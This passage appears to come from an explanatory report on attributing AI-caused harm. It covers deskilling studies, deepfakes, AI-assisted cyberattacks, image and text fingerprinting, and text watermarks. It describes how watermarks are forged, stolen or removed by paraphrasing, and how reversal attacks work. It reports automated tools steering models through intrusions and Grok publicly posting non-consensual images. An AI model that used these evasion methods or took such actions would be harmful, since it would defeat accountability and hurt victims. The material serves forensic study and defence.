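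OpenAI had also started to redirect sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considered safer, so the model a user selected at the start of a conversation did not necessarily write the reply at issue. Only the company's internal records could show which model did. OpenAI's general policy is to delete a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. A user who deletes a conversation out of embarrassment may therefore destroy the best evidence before anyone recognises the harm.

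A company can sometimes preserve an old model and run it again, but a harm that builds up over years may involve dozens of versions and several suppliers. For example, a doctor who relies on AI may gradually become less skilled at working without it, even if none of its outputs are wrong.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish clinics had introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared only procedures done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) before and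 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

This was an observational study, and other explanations remain possible. The clinics' workload rose from 795 procedures in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI, and busier doctors may miss more. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the original 28.4 per cent. A loss of unaided skill alone would probably not lower the assisted rate that much, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The result is a good reason to suspect that skills declined, but a trial that randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not would be much stronger evidence.

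If the effect is real, it would be almost impossible to trace in a single patient. An adenoma typically takes about ten years to become cancer, and most never do. A patient diagnosed with cancer in 2032 might find the record of a colonoscopy from 2022, which would correctly state that the doctor did not use AI. The harm would have come from using the software in other people's examinations, which changed the doctor's habits. This breaks the second link, the involvement of AI, as well as the fourth, so the editor of an incident database would have no grounds to record the case.

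The Polish researchers could still look for the harm because they compared groups of patients rather than trying to explain each missed growth. They also had a baseline from before the system was introduced. Clinics that don't record their performance before adopting AI can't make that comparison later.

### Sources that people can hide

With deniable harm, the chain breaks earlier, between knowing that AI was involved and identifying the system and version. The most familiar example is anonymous deepfakes, which dominate the unattributed incidents that Richards and colleagues counted. The picture usually comes with no record of the program that made it, and identifying the program from the picture alone is technically difficult.

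How easily harmful material can be traced to a model depends largely on how people distribute it. Gomez and colleagues report that xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak of one incident. Grok posted many of these publicly on X in replies from its own account, so there was little doubt about the source. If users had made the same images with a program on their own computers, each victim might have had only an image file as evidence of the source.

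That program would probably use an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters are published, so that anyone can run or alter it without the developer's knowledge. The user's requests never reach the developer, so the only record of them is on the user's own machine, where it is easy to delete.

Some sellers illegally resell access to commercial models through other people's accounts. The developer may then have a complete record of a request, including the exact model version, but link it to the wrong customer. Investigators could in principle identify the model and still not know who used it.

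Attackers used both methods in a wave of cyberattacks in autumn 2026. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets one program send requests to another, in this case to a model.) The tools direct a model through an attack, from finding a weakness to exploiting it. They were built for security testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission.

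An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows how little the attacker has to contribute. In a talk quoted by Johnson, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that the attacker picked the target and asked the model to find a way in. After 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a weakness in a database. Loui could describe the attacker's instructions, so attackers sometimes leave evidence of how they used AI. Other analysts told Johnson that hackers were increasingly writing new software for each attack. Security companies have traditionally identified groups by the tools they reuse, which works less well when hackers do this.

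The NCSC named six of the tools, of which Artex was receiving the most attention, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). A tool's name doesn't establish which model was directing the attack, but the agency's advice didn't depend on knowing the model. It said the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools also generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which helps defenders spot them, although the NCSC warned that future tools may be stealthier.

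### Counting attacks when the cause is only suspected

Reports of data breaches in Japan rose steeply in the same months. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission received fewer than 200 a month from April to June 2026 and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the September total at 303, so the daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October.

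*Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of attackers using AI. The timing fits the NCSC's account, and a sudden rise across many companies would be expected if attacks became cheaper. But the commission counted breaches, and a company that has just discovered an intruder can report a breach without any evidence that the attacker used a model.

Reports can also rise much faster than attacks because companies share cloud services, and one successful attack on a provider can oblige many of its customers to report. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. In a private survey, breaches at such providers rose from fewer than 10 a month until the summer to 52 in November, about a fifth of all the cases counted.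 Some of October's increase may reflect the same effect.

The commission's figures understate the total because they exclude financial and telecommunications firms. But the widely quoted figure of 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, counts many individuals more than once. The reports are strong evidence that data breaches surged, but weaker evidence that AI was the reason. To estimate AI's share, someone would have to investigate a sample of the attacks and group reports that came from the same attack.

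### Dismissing real evidence as fake

The spread of convincing fakes also helps people who want to deny something real. A politician caught on tape can say AI made the recording. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the *liar's dividend*. An investigator then has to show that AI didn't make the recording, rather than trace a fake to the software that produced it.

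In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician made this false claim. When the scandal was reported in text, the denial increased support for the politician, including among people from other parties. It worked better than saying nothing or apologising. The denial had little effect when the scandal was reported on video.

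The result for video may not last. The paper first appeared online in early 2024, before tools for making realistic video became cheap and common, when viewers had better reasons to trust what they saw. The experiments also measured immediate reactions to a single denial, whereas in real scandals journalists and opponents usually get to answer.

The tactic has already come up in a lawsuit over an automated system. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, and his family sued. Their lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the system's safety. Reuters reported in April 2023 that Tesla's lawyers would not vouch for the recordings, arguing that Musk is a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for their public statements.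 The manufacturer and product were never in doubt, but the possibility of deepfakes still let Tesla question whether the recordings were real.

### Blaming AI too soon

People can also make the opposite mistake and see AI where there is no evidence of it. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures disrupted Microsoft's email and office software, payments at JPMorgan Chase, Apple's online services and an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA). A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. By 18 November, Mathis (2026) had published an article under the headline *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*

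A week later, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, said that the government and several of the companies had found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI was not involved. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update. Outsiders have to rely heavily on these explanations because the companies hold the records, although the companies also have reputations to protect. Still, five failures in a week are not evidence of a common cause, and each company gave an ordinary explanation.

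AI may have contributed indirectly to an outage at the NSA. In October, AI helped to find serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did not restart properly after this work. By his account, AI might pass the but-for test, since without the discovery there would have been no urgent patching that month. Yet the model that helped to find the weaknesses worked as intended. An engineer trying to prevent another such outage needs to know why the systems failed to restart, and would learn little from knowing which model was involved.

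## Can a model be identified from its output alone?

An investigator with no logs and no help from the company still has the output, such as a picture, a recording or a text. Models leave statistical traces in what they produce, and software can sometimes use these to identify the source. Given an unedited picture and a list of about 25 possible generators, the best software is right 95 to 99 per cent of the time. Accuracy falls if someone has edited the picture or if the true source isn't on the list, and both are common with anonymous deepfakes. With text, software can often identify the company but almost never the exact model if it is recent. These results cover only pictures and text, so they don't show how well the same approach would work on the recording of the grandmother's call.

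### Why models leave fingerprints

A *fingerprint* is a statistical trace that a model leaves in its outputs without anyone intending it, unlike a watermark, which the provider adds on purpose. The idea comes from camera forensics. Irregularities in a camera's sensor leave the same faint pattern in every photograph it takes, and examiners use that pattern to match photographs to cameras.

Image generators leave patterns for a different reason. Many of them first create a picture in compressed form, which a component called a *decoder* then expands into pixels. The decoder has to fill in the fine texture, and it tends to do so in the same way whatever the picture shows. A computer usually stores each of a pixel's three colour values as eight binary digits. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution as Retrieval*, exposed the decoder's texture by keeping only the last three digits of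 each value, which barely affect the visible colour. The result looks like noise, but the noise in one generator's pictures was similar enough to distinguish them from other generators' pictures.

In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) tested whether their software responds to such texture. They added the fine detail from one generator's picture to a real photograph, a plain grey square or a picture from a different generator. The stronger the added detail, the more often the software named the generator it came from. This still happened, though less often, when they cut the detail into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and shuffled them. The software was therefore responding mostly to local texture, not to the subject or composition. The experiment also suggests that a forger could plant one model's fingerprint in another model's picture, although Livne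 and colleagues did not set out to test that.

### Known candidates and unknown sources

In *closed-set attribution*, investigators assume that the source of an output is on a fixed list of candidates and ask which one fits best. *Open-set attribution* also allows for a source that the software has never seen, so "none of these" is a possible answer.

A firm that wants to know which of its five licensed image generators an employee used has a closed-set problem. The police in Westfield would have faced an open-set problem even if they had found the fake pictures, because the pictures could have come from any program on the internet.

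Closed-set software always selects one of its candidates, even when none is right. For example, the software that Livne and colleagues built has no category for real photographs, so it will attribute a real photograph to a generator.

### Raw-Patch Attribution, step by step

Livne and colleagues call their method Raw-Patch Attribution. It needs only the picture, with no access to the generator or to the instructions that the user typed. To prepare it, they trained a small neural network on 750 pictures from each candidate generator. It then handles a new picture in three steps:

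1. The software cuts the picture into squares, or patches, of 64 by 64 pixels. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 256 patches.
2. The network scores each patch against every candidate. With 25 candidates, each patch gets 25 scores.
3. The software averages each candidate's scores over all the patches and names the candidate with the highest average.

If *s*(*i*, *k*) is the score of patch *i* for candidate *k*, and there are *P* patches, the candidate's final score is:

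S(k) = [s(1, k) + s(2, k) + … + s(P, k)] / P

When the picture doesn't divide evenly, the patches at the edges overlap, and the software gives them less weight so that every pixel counts equally.

Averaging over patches of a picture helps because a single patch may show only blank sky, and errors in different patches partly cancel out. In a test with 25 generators, one patch identified the right generator 91.9 per cent of the time. Using sixteen patches raised this to 98.2 per cent, and using all 256 raised it to 98.9 per cent. Small patches also make better use of limited training data. With only 75 training pictures for each of 20 generators, a network that processed whole pictures was correct 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 98.6 per cent for one that averaged over 64-pixel patches.

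The 98.9 per cent result comes from the DRAGON collection, in which all 25 generators worked from the same captions, so a picture's subject gave no clue to its source. On OpenFake, a more varied collection of pictures from 27 open and commercial generators, the method was right 95.0 per cent of the time. The best of the four earlier methods that Livne and colleagues tested scored 62.0 per cent on DRAGON and 57.3 per cent on OpenFake.

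These are very good results for closed-set attribution, but each DRAGON generator ran with only one combination of settings. Livne and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fingerprint comes from the model itself and how much from settings such as the number of processing steps. A user who changes the settings might weaken the fingerprint.

### Why variants look like their parents

About 85 per cent of the method's errors were confusions between models in the same family or between neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight generator. Many of these models are *fine-tuned* variants, which developers make by training a published model a little further, perhaps to produce more realistic faces. A variant keeps most of the original model's parameters and often its decoder, so its images have nearly the same texture.

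The network's internal measurements reflect this ancestry even though it received no information about which models were related. When Livne and colleagues grouped the 27 OpenFake generators by similarity, seven of the eight members of the Flux family ended up together, including HiDream, which reuses Flux's decoder.

An investigator may therefore be able to identify the model family with confidence but not the specific model. Open-weight models make this a common problem, since model-sharing websites already host hundreds of thousands of versions. A court deciding which developer to hold responsible may find that the fingerprint matches a company's original model and a hobbyist's altered version equally well.

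### When the source is not on the list

To test open-set attribution, Livne and colleagues trained the network on 17 of the OpenFake generators and held back the other 10. The software answered "unknown" when its best score fell below a cut-off, which they set so that it accepted 95 per cent of pictures from the generators it was trained on. They repeated the test with five random splits.

How well this worked depended heavily on the generator. The software recognised 99 per cent of pictures from Google's Imagen 4 as coming from an unknown source, 77 per cent from OpenAI's GPT Image 1, and 49 per cent from Flux.1 Dev, which usually had relatives among the 17. It recognised only 3 per cent from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6, and attributed the rest to other generators. Midjourney 7 was among the known generators when Midjourney 6 was tested as an unknown one, which may explain that failure, but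 no such relative explains the result for DALL·E 3. An investigator can't tell in advance how reliably the software will recognise a new generator's pictures as coming from an unknown source.

*IncreFA* (Qin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Its system learns to recognise new generators as they appear, and is trained on artificial "unknown" examples made by blending the features of pictures from different known generators. It detected 98.93 per cent of pictures from unseen sources. But the test used only two generators, Nano Banana and Imagen 3, as unseen sources, whereas Livne and colleagues held out 25 generators at least once. Imagen 3 was neither the easiest nor the hardest of those 25 to detect, with a detection rate of 64 per cent. The newer system may well be better, but two generators are too few to show that it would detect a new one as difficult as DALL·E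 3.

A company that only wants to know whether its own model made a picture has a narrower problem, but unknown sources still make it harder. In *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026) trained a classifier to separate DALL·E 3's pictures from all others. It did well on the generators in its training data and worse on newer ones. They improved it by adding unlabelled pictures from the internet and treating them all as coming from other sources. Because some may have come from DALL·E 3, they limited how much this extra training could reduce accuracy on pictures with known sources.

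Once someone knows that a new generator exists, adding it to the list of candidates can be quick. Wang and colleagues keep a register with a few sample pictures from each generator and look for the closest match to the picture under investigation. With ten samples from each of nine generators, their method was right 54.0 per cent of the time. Livne and colleagues reached about 72 per cent under the same test conditions. Both methods need samples, though, and an investigator cannot get them from a variant that a fraudster keeps on a home computer.

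Fingerprints can still be useful when nobody can name the source. Livne and colleagues used their software to sort unlabelled pictures from the ten held-out generators into groups. Across the five splits, it formed between five and nine groups, and on average 93 per cent of the pictures in a group came from its main generator. Most of the mistakes merged pictures from closely related generators. An investigator could use such groups to link several anonymous deepfakes to one unidentified tool, or at least to one family of tools.

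### After compression, blur and reposting

The standard version of Raw-Patch Attribution relies mostly on fine detail, which blurring and JPEG compression remove. When Livne and colleagues filtered out the finer half of the detail in the DRAGON pictures, accuracy fell to 13.8 per cent. When they filtered out the coarser half, which carries most of the visible content, accuracy was 46.1 per cent.

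They then trained a second version on both clean and damaged pictures. It learned to use coarser texture, and was right 83.3 per cent of the time with the finer half removed. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly, from 98.9 to 98.0 per cent. The second version also stayed fairly accurate on compressed, resized and cropped pictures, and did worst on heavily blurred ones. The tests applied one kind of damage at a time and did not include deliberate attempts to defeat the software.

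Pictures on social media have usually been processed more than that. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent pictures from seven generators through Telegram, WeChat and Facebook and downloaded them again. Their method runs a picture twice through a suspect model's encoder, which compresses it, and decoder, which reconstructs it. It then compares the changes from the two passes at each level of detail. These changes differ between pictures the model made and other pictures.

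In its strongest form, with reference pictures from all the competing sources, the method identified the right generator from among seven for 99.8 per cent of untouched pictures and 87.2 per cent of pictures that had passed through the platforms. Reposting alone can therefore raise the error rate from almost zero to about one in eight. These figures don't show whether the method is better than that of Livne and colleagues, who used other pictures and more candidates.

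The method became less reliable with each additional edit. After a single edit, such as a change in brightness, it ranked a true match above a false one about 98 per cent of the time. That fell to 86 per cent after two edits and 64 per cent after three, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Someone who crops a picture, adds a filter and posts it again may remove most of the evidence without meaning to.

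Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that evidence from the decoder can't reliably distinguish two generators that share one, a limit that better software of this kind can't remove. The method also requires a copy of the encoder and decoder. Investigators can download these for an open-weight model but would have to obtain them from the company for a closed one.

### Which model wrote this text?

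The identifying marks in a model's text are its habits of style and punctuation. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that leading language models can recognise many of these habits in each other's writing. For example, the models identified GPT's hedged claims and missing comma before "and" in lists, Claude's spaces around dashes, and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks.

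Establishing that AI wrote a text is now much easier than identifying which AI wrote it. In the same study, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. The second link in the chain, that AI was involved, may therefore be fairly secure for an unedited text of reasonable length.

Desai and colleagues tested whether the models could also name the source. They collected 2,542 English texts from 34 models made by 11 laboratories. Each model wrote short stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same 75 prompts. The researchers then showed five leading models one text at a time and asked which model had written it. The five had no list of candidates, no internet access and no samples for comparison.

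| Model that judged the texts | Named the right laboratory | Named the right family | Named the exact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

A family here means a product line such as Claude Opus, and an exact model means a release such as Claude Opus 5.5. The best judge, Fable 5.2, named the right laboratory for 99.8 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35.1 per cent of texts from the other eight laboratories. It did just as well on OpenAI's and Google's texts as on Anthropic's, so it wasn't simply recognising its own company's style.

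The exact model was harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named it correctly for 64 per cent of texts from the three oldest models, which came out before mid-2025, but for only one text in 1,792 from the 24 models released in 2026. The strongest judges usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead. Desai and colleagues think that success depends on how much of a model's writing the judge saw in training, and text from a new model has had little time to accumulate online. Investigators will often face this harder case, because the model behind a recent harm is likely to be recent too.

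The texts were also easier to judge than many from real incidents. The models wrote them with default settings, nobody edited them, and few were short. Only 29 of the 973 texts from the three large laboratories had fewer than 500 words. Fable 5.2 attributed all 29 correctly, but a scam message or a chatbot reply may be only a few lines long. Language seems to matter less. Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 47.4 per cent of opinion pieces in seven languages other than English, close to its overall score in English.

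The 99.8 per cent figure is how often Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory when a model from one of the three large laboratories wrote the text. Someone trying to trace an anonymous text needs to know how often an answer such as "Anthropic" is correct. In this test, "Anthropic" was correct only 51 per cent of the time and "OpenAI" only 39 per cent, because Fable 5.2 also gave those answers for many texts from smaller laboratories. Both percentages would be higher in a sample in which most of the texts came from the large laboratories.

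### Models that learn from other models

Many of these mistakes may come from *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers use it to pass on a stronger model's abilities cheaply, but the new model can also pick up the stronger model's style. Software that looks for that style may then attribute the new model's output to the wrong company.

The clearest example is Kimi, a series of models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Fable 5.2 identified Moonshot as the source of 93 per cent of texts by Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and 77 per cent of those by K2.6, released in April. It never identified Moonshot as the source of texts by K3, released in July. The three strongest judges attributed almost all of K3's texts to Claude, and did the same with texts by GLM-5.3, a model from another Chinese company, Zhipu. Anthropic has accused both companies of distilling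 Claude.

A simpler explanation may be that Fable 5.2 guessed a famous name, since its training data ends in June 2026, before K3 came out. Desai and colleagues checked this by reading the judges' reasons. For most of the open-weight models, the judges cited few of Claude's distinctive habits when they attributed texts to it, which does look like guessing. K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. The judges found Claude's dry wit in their texts, and some noticed its spaced dashes or its way of ending a piece. These habits were all much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical comparison of writing style found the same shift.

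This evidence fits distillation but doesn't prove it, since two companies could develop a similar style in other ways. Either way, if K3 wrote a harmful text, the best available judge would probably attribute it to Anthropic, and a second and third judge would agree. Their agreement would add little evidence, because all three would be relying on the same similarity in style.

### How much a match proves

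Even a test with low error rates can give weak evidence when there are many possible sources. Suppose a test for model A correctly identifies 95 per cent of A's pictures and wrongly matches 1 per cent of pictures from any other source. An anonymous picture could have come from any of 100 models, all equally likely, and the test says that it matches A.

It is tempting to conclude that A is 99 per cent likely to be the source, because the test is wrong about other sources only 1 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. To see the error, imagine 10,000 pictures, 100 from each model. The test matches 95 of A's 100 pictures. It also matches 1 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 99 pictures. Only 95 of the 194 matches are correct, or about 49 per cent. As a formula:

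P(A given a match) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49

The 0.01 next to each 0.95 is the probability of A before the test, and 0.99 is the combined probability of all the other models. If other evidence shortens the list of possible models, the same match gives A a much higher probability.

| Equally likely sources | Probability that a match to A is right |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99% |
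| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

The error rates in this example are invented, but Wang and colleagues report comparable real ones in their platform study. They set a cut-off in advance, aiming for 1 per cent false matches. On pictures that had passed through the three platforms, the strongest version of their method caught 66 per cent of true matches and wrongly accepted 0.7 per cent of non-matches. If those rates held for 100 equally likely sources, a match would again be right about 49 per cent of the time.

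The calculation also assumes that the test confuses A with every other model equally often, which is not true of close relatives. Suppose that three of the other 99 models are variants of A with the same decoder, and the test also matches their pictures to A 95 per cent of the time. The probability that A made the picture then drops to 20 per cent, while the probability that A or one of the variants made it is 80 per cent. An expert could honestly tell a court that the picture probably came from this family, but not that it probably came from A.

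A second test can help if it relies on different evidence. In the original example, another match from an independent test with the same error rates would raise the probability from 49 to 99 per cent. Two programs that examine the same decoder texture are not independent and would probably make the same mistake about a variant.

A test that finds no match is also evidence. If two models are equally likely suspects and the picture is unaltered, a failure to match model A reduces the probability that A made the picture from 50 to about 5 per cent. With the error rates measured on social media pictures, the probability falls only to about 25 per cent. A company that wants to clear its model should therefore test the original file rather than a copy from Facebook.

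An expert's statement that a picture "matches" a model is of little use to a court without the error rates, the list of sources the expert considered and the reasons for leaving others out. In the 100-model example, the match raises the probability that A made the picture from 1 to 49 per cent, so a claim against A based on the match alone would narrowly fail a test of more likely than not. An investigator can accept weaker evidence, because a wrong lead does less harm than a wrong judgment, and the match is a good reason to ask A's developer for its records first.

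### From the model to the user

Everyone who uses a model produces outputs with the same fingerprint. If an examiner proved that Midjourney made a fake picture of a student, the police would still have to find out which user had asked for it. They would need an account record, a payment record or the device on which someone saved the file.

Using a model to write a text can also hide the person behind it. Desai and colleagues found that leading models can sometimes name a human author from the writing alone. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 28 per cent of recently published peer reviews that a separate detector had not labelled as AI-written. For reviews the detector had labelled as AI-written, the models tested named the reviewer only 1 to 4 per cent of the time.

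Identifying the model may not reveal which product the user chose. Several websites may rent the same model, and their pictures could carry the same fingerprint even if only one of the sites blocks requests for fake nudes. If the fault was a missing filter, the investigator would know whose model made the picture but not whose website failed to block the request.

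## What can watermarks, logs and version records prove?

If the website in that example had logged the request, investigators wouldn't have to guess which site failed to block it. Fingerprints arise by accident from how models work, but companies can also create evidence deliberately by watermarking outputs, logging what their systems do and recording every change to a product. Complete records can settle which system and version produced an output. The text watermarks now in use mostly identify a company's models as a group, and neither watermarks nor records can show on their own that an output caused harm.

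### How a text watermark works

A *watermark* is a signal that a provider deliberately puts into outputs so that people can recognise them later. In text, the signal can consist entirely of word choices. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a design that works in three steps:

1. Before the model picks each word, software uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a favoured set and the rest. The division looks random and changes from word to word.
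2. The software makes the favoured words more likely. This has little effect where only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack".
3. To check a text later, someone with the key repeats the division for each word and counts how many words came from the favoured set.

Language models actually write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, but the counting works the same way.

A writer who doesn't know the key will use favoured words about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

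z = (G − gT) / √(T × g × (1 − g))

Here *T* is the number of words, *G* is the number from the favoured set, and *g* is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured words. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Suppose that 140 of the 200 words in a text come from the favoured set, and chance predicts half:

z = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7

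An unmarked text would score this high about once in 100 million times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as marked if z is above 4, which happens by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked texts. At that rate, a platform that checked 10 million unmarked texts would wrongly flag about 300.

Short texts are harder to identify. If 35 of 50 words come from the favoured set, the share is still 70 per cent, but z is only 2.8. Editing also lowers z. If someone replaces half of the 200 words, the 100 original words still include about 70 favoured ones, but the 100 new words add only about 50, so *G* falls to about 120 and z to about 2.8. In this design z actually falls further, because changing one word also changes which words are favoured in the next position.

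### What a mark in Claude's text shows

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has marked text from its Gemini consumer products since 2024 with a method called SynthID-Text. Anthropic uses a version of the same method. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", a random number normally settles the choice. The watermark replaces that random number with one computed from a secret key and the last few words. Claude uses each word as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a text follow the key.

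Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that carry the mark, including several that Anthropic released before it began marking text in August 2026. For six of these older models, the mark may be missing if a customer has changed the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

A detected mark indicates that Claude probably processed the text. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or only translated or heavily edited a person's writing. A missing mark proves even less, since the text may be too short for detection or someone may have rewritten it.

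A watermark may not identify the model version either. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) found very similar patterns of word choice in four Claude models, as one would expect if they share the same watermark keys. If they do, a detector could link a harmful text to Claude but not to the release that produced it.

Companies can choose what a watermark reveals. Nemecek and colleagues describe watermarks that carry a short message, such as a model version or an account number. A version number would help investigators without revealing anything about the user, but an account number would let the company trace every marked text to a customer. A company could also do this by giving each customer a separate key. Anthropic states that its watermark contains no identifying information, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check this.

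### How well marks survive

Even when the text has not been edited, watermark detection rates vary greatly between tests. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4 per cent of marked texts of 200 tokens with their own watermark, which changes how likely each word is. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, in a setting that leaves those probabilities unchanged. They detected 39 per cent of 200-token prose passages with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unmarked texts. At 400 tokens, they detected 59 per cent from one model and 56 per cent from the other.

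The detector was barely better than guessing at finding the watermark in computer code. Code leaves a model few choices about what to write next, and between 25 and 31 per cent of the samples were identical with and without the watermark. This kind of watermark would therefore be of little use in tracing the software from an AI-assisted cyberattack. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector, and Google's and Anthropic's detectors may do better, but neither company has published the error rates of its deployed system.

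Light editing usually leaves enough marked words for a detector to find the watermark, but rewriting removes much of the signal. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different watermark on two models and had a third model paraphrase the marked texts. The detector then found the mark in 34.9 per cent of texts from one model and 57.0 per cent from the other. It wrongly flagged at most 1.1 per cent of paraphrased texts that had never been marked.

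*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) reports much worse results for three common watermarking methods, including the public version of SynthID-Text. Before any editing, the detectors found the mark in only 20 of 90 texts. Tamim and Khan then had a model paraphrase those 20 texts repeatedly, and 199 of the 200 usable paraphrases lost the mark. One detector flagged 5.4 per cent of paraphrased human writing as marked.

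Tamim and Khan conclude that this evidence would not meet the *Daubert* standard, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. One of its factors is whether the method has a known error rate. Twenty texts are too few to establish the error rate of any of the three methods. But the gap between these results and those of Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggests that a court can't apply one study's error rate to another detector, model or length of text.

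Newer watermarks may be harder to remove. In tests reported in *SAMark* (2026), a new watermark remained detectable after heavy paraphrasing that removed most of the older ones.

Forgery is a more serious problem for a company that has done nothing wrong. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) reported that an attacker who spent less than $50 could forge or remove the watermarks they tested more than 80 per cent of the time on average. They tested earlier designs, so the figure isn't an estimate for Claude or Gemini. Tamim and Khan mention that a watermark can also mislead because a model trained on marked text may pick it up. If a rival had distilled Claude, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot did, the rival's outputs might carry traces of Anthropic's watermark.

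Marks on pictures and recordings raise the same concern. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could try to give it an AI mark. If that worked, a detector's result would support the kind of false denial that produces the liar's dividend.

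### Signed records attached to a file

A company can also attach a signed record to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records *content credentials*. A credential can show which camera or AI system made a picture, when it was made and how it was later edited. The software that writes the record adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. If someone alters the record, the signature no longer matches.

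A text watermark is part of the text, so it survives copying and pasting, but reading it requires a secret key and gives only a probability. A picture's credential is a separate record that any compatible program can read, and it can hold far more detail, including the name of the product. A valid signature also leaves much less doubt about who signed the record than a watermark does about who wrote a text.

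The signature doesn't make the record true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the C2PA standard's only security claims are that software can detect tampering with the credential and changes to certain parts of the file. Young and colleagues also stress that a reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

Credentials are easy to lose, which is the larger problem for tracing. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. An investigator can't treat a missing credential as suspicious, because most genuine pictures don't have one either. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that a missing credential would be informative only if nearly all content carried one, whether or not AI made it.

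Young and colleagues recommend combining watermarks with signed records. The provider hides a reference number in the picture as a watermark and keeps a copy of the signed record under that number. If uploading the picture removes the record attached to it, software can read the watermark and retrieve the copy. This would not have helped the grandmother much, because a phone call transmits sound and not a file. She could have found a mark only if the audio had a watermark that survived both the phone line and the answering machine.

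### What the law requires

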